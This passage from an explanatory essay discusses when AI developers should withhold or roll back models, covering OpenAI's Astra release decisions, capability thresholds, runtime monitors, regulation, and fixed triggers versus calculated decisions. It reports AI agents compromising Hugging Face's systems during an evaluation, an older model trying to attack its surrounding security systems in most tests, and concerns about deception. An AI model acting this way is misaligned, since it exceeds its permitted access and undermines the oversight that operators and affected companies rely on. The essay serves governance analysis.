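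This decision had a firmer basis than the one about GPT-4o because the evaluations measured the faults in question. People still had to decide how much regression was too much. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, approved of the decision but noted that the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. In its public explanation, OpenAI also did not quantify that harm or the value of the improvements it gave up.

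Withholding a model before release usually causes smaller losses than withdrawing it later. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody depended on it, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Given the losses in the weekly example, OpenAI should withhold a model if the probability of a serious fault is above 8%. If the improvements were worth 50 units instead of 8, that threshold would rise to 50%. An influence diagram could therefore have changed the decision only if OpenAI thought the improvements were very valuable or serious harm was unlikely.

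The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o rollback, to treat hallucination and deception as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for these behaviours mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch.

### Published triggers and official duties

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has fixed triggers based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

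- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that its first Astra model had reached the threshold. In August 2026 it said it could not rule this out, expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. This resembles acting on the upper end of a range of probabilities instead of the average. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

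OpenAI separately paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, until they met new safety and security requirements.

Part of the evidence for releasing Astra came from tests designed to induce a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra did not try it in any. As with planted faults, this result is stronger evidence if more tests were run.

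OpenAI added a monitor to the deployed version of Astra that automatically stops a single task when the model seems to be acting without authorisation. The company warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but does not give a false-alarm rate. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users may be able to review the action and continue, so a false alarm can delay them by only a few seconds. A task that runs through the company's programming interface stops without that option, so a false alarm can end the whole task.

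OpenAI also introduced a framework for reporting misalignment in September 2026 and disclosed six incidents under it, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Reports like these could help an operator estimate base rates, provided they also show how much the models were used. A duty to report an incident is different from a rule about when to withdraw the model.

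Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. This trigger, like OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, was based on dangerous capabilities, so neither would have applied to a sycophantic update or a server fault.

Official rules require companies to act in some cases but leave most of the judgement to them. Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it breaks the Act. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

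In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends having mechanisms to override or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and making people responsible for them. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but it is not yet known whether they will cover withdrawing a deployed model.

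### Fixed triggers or a calculation each time

A company can set a fixed trigger in advance, such as "roll back after any alarm", or it can calculate what to do each time from the current evidence and losses.

Triggers are faster than discussion, and speed can matter more than finding the best action. In the weekly example, leaving the model in service during two days of discussion after an alarm adds 4.2 units to the expected loss, while pausing it immediately when rolling back would have been better adds only 3.4.

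A trigger is also harder to manipulate under commercial pressure than a calculation. Someone who wants to keep a model running after an alarm can change the calculation's result by cutting the assumed harm from a faulty update by a little more than half. Few outsiders could prove the new figure wrong, because people disagree so much about such losses. If the company has published a trigger, anyone who knows about the alarm can see whether the company followed the rule. This advantage is smaller if the rule is vague. OpenAI's "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a release, but outsiders who do not know what the bar is cannot check whether the next model meets it.

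Companies can also rewrite their triggers, as Anthropic has done several times with its scaling policy. Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford who also commented for the Science Media Centre, argues that decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and calls for independent oversight. He warns that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may not remove its cause.

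The main weakness of a trigger is that it responds only to what its designers thought to measure. OpenAI had evaluations that could block the GPT-4o update, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. A calculation would also have missed sycophancy if nobody had included it among the faults, though it could have given some weight to the testers' unease.

A trigger can also go out of date. In the weekly example, rolling back after every alarm is nearly as good as the best policy, but it would become worse than ignoring the alarms if an update raised the false-alarm rate above the break-even rate.

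It therefore makes sense for the company to do the calculation before any alarm and use the result to set the trigger. It would repeat the calculation on fixed dates and after any change to the model, the detector or the number of customers who depend on the service. Staff could override the trigger in an emergency, but someone outside the product team should have to approve a decision to keep a model running once the trigger has been met. Where a sudden pause could be dangerous, as in a hospital, the trigger should lead to a tested fallback instead of a shutdown.
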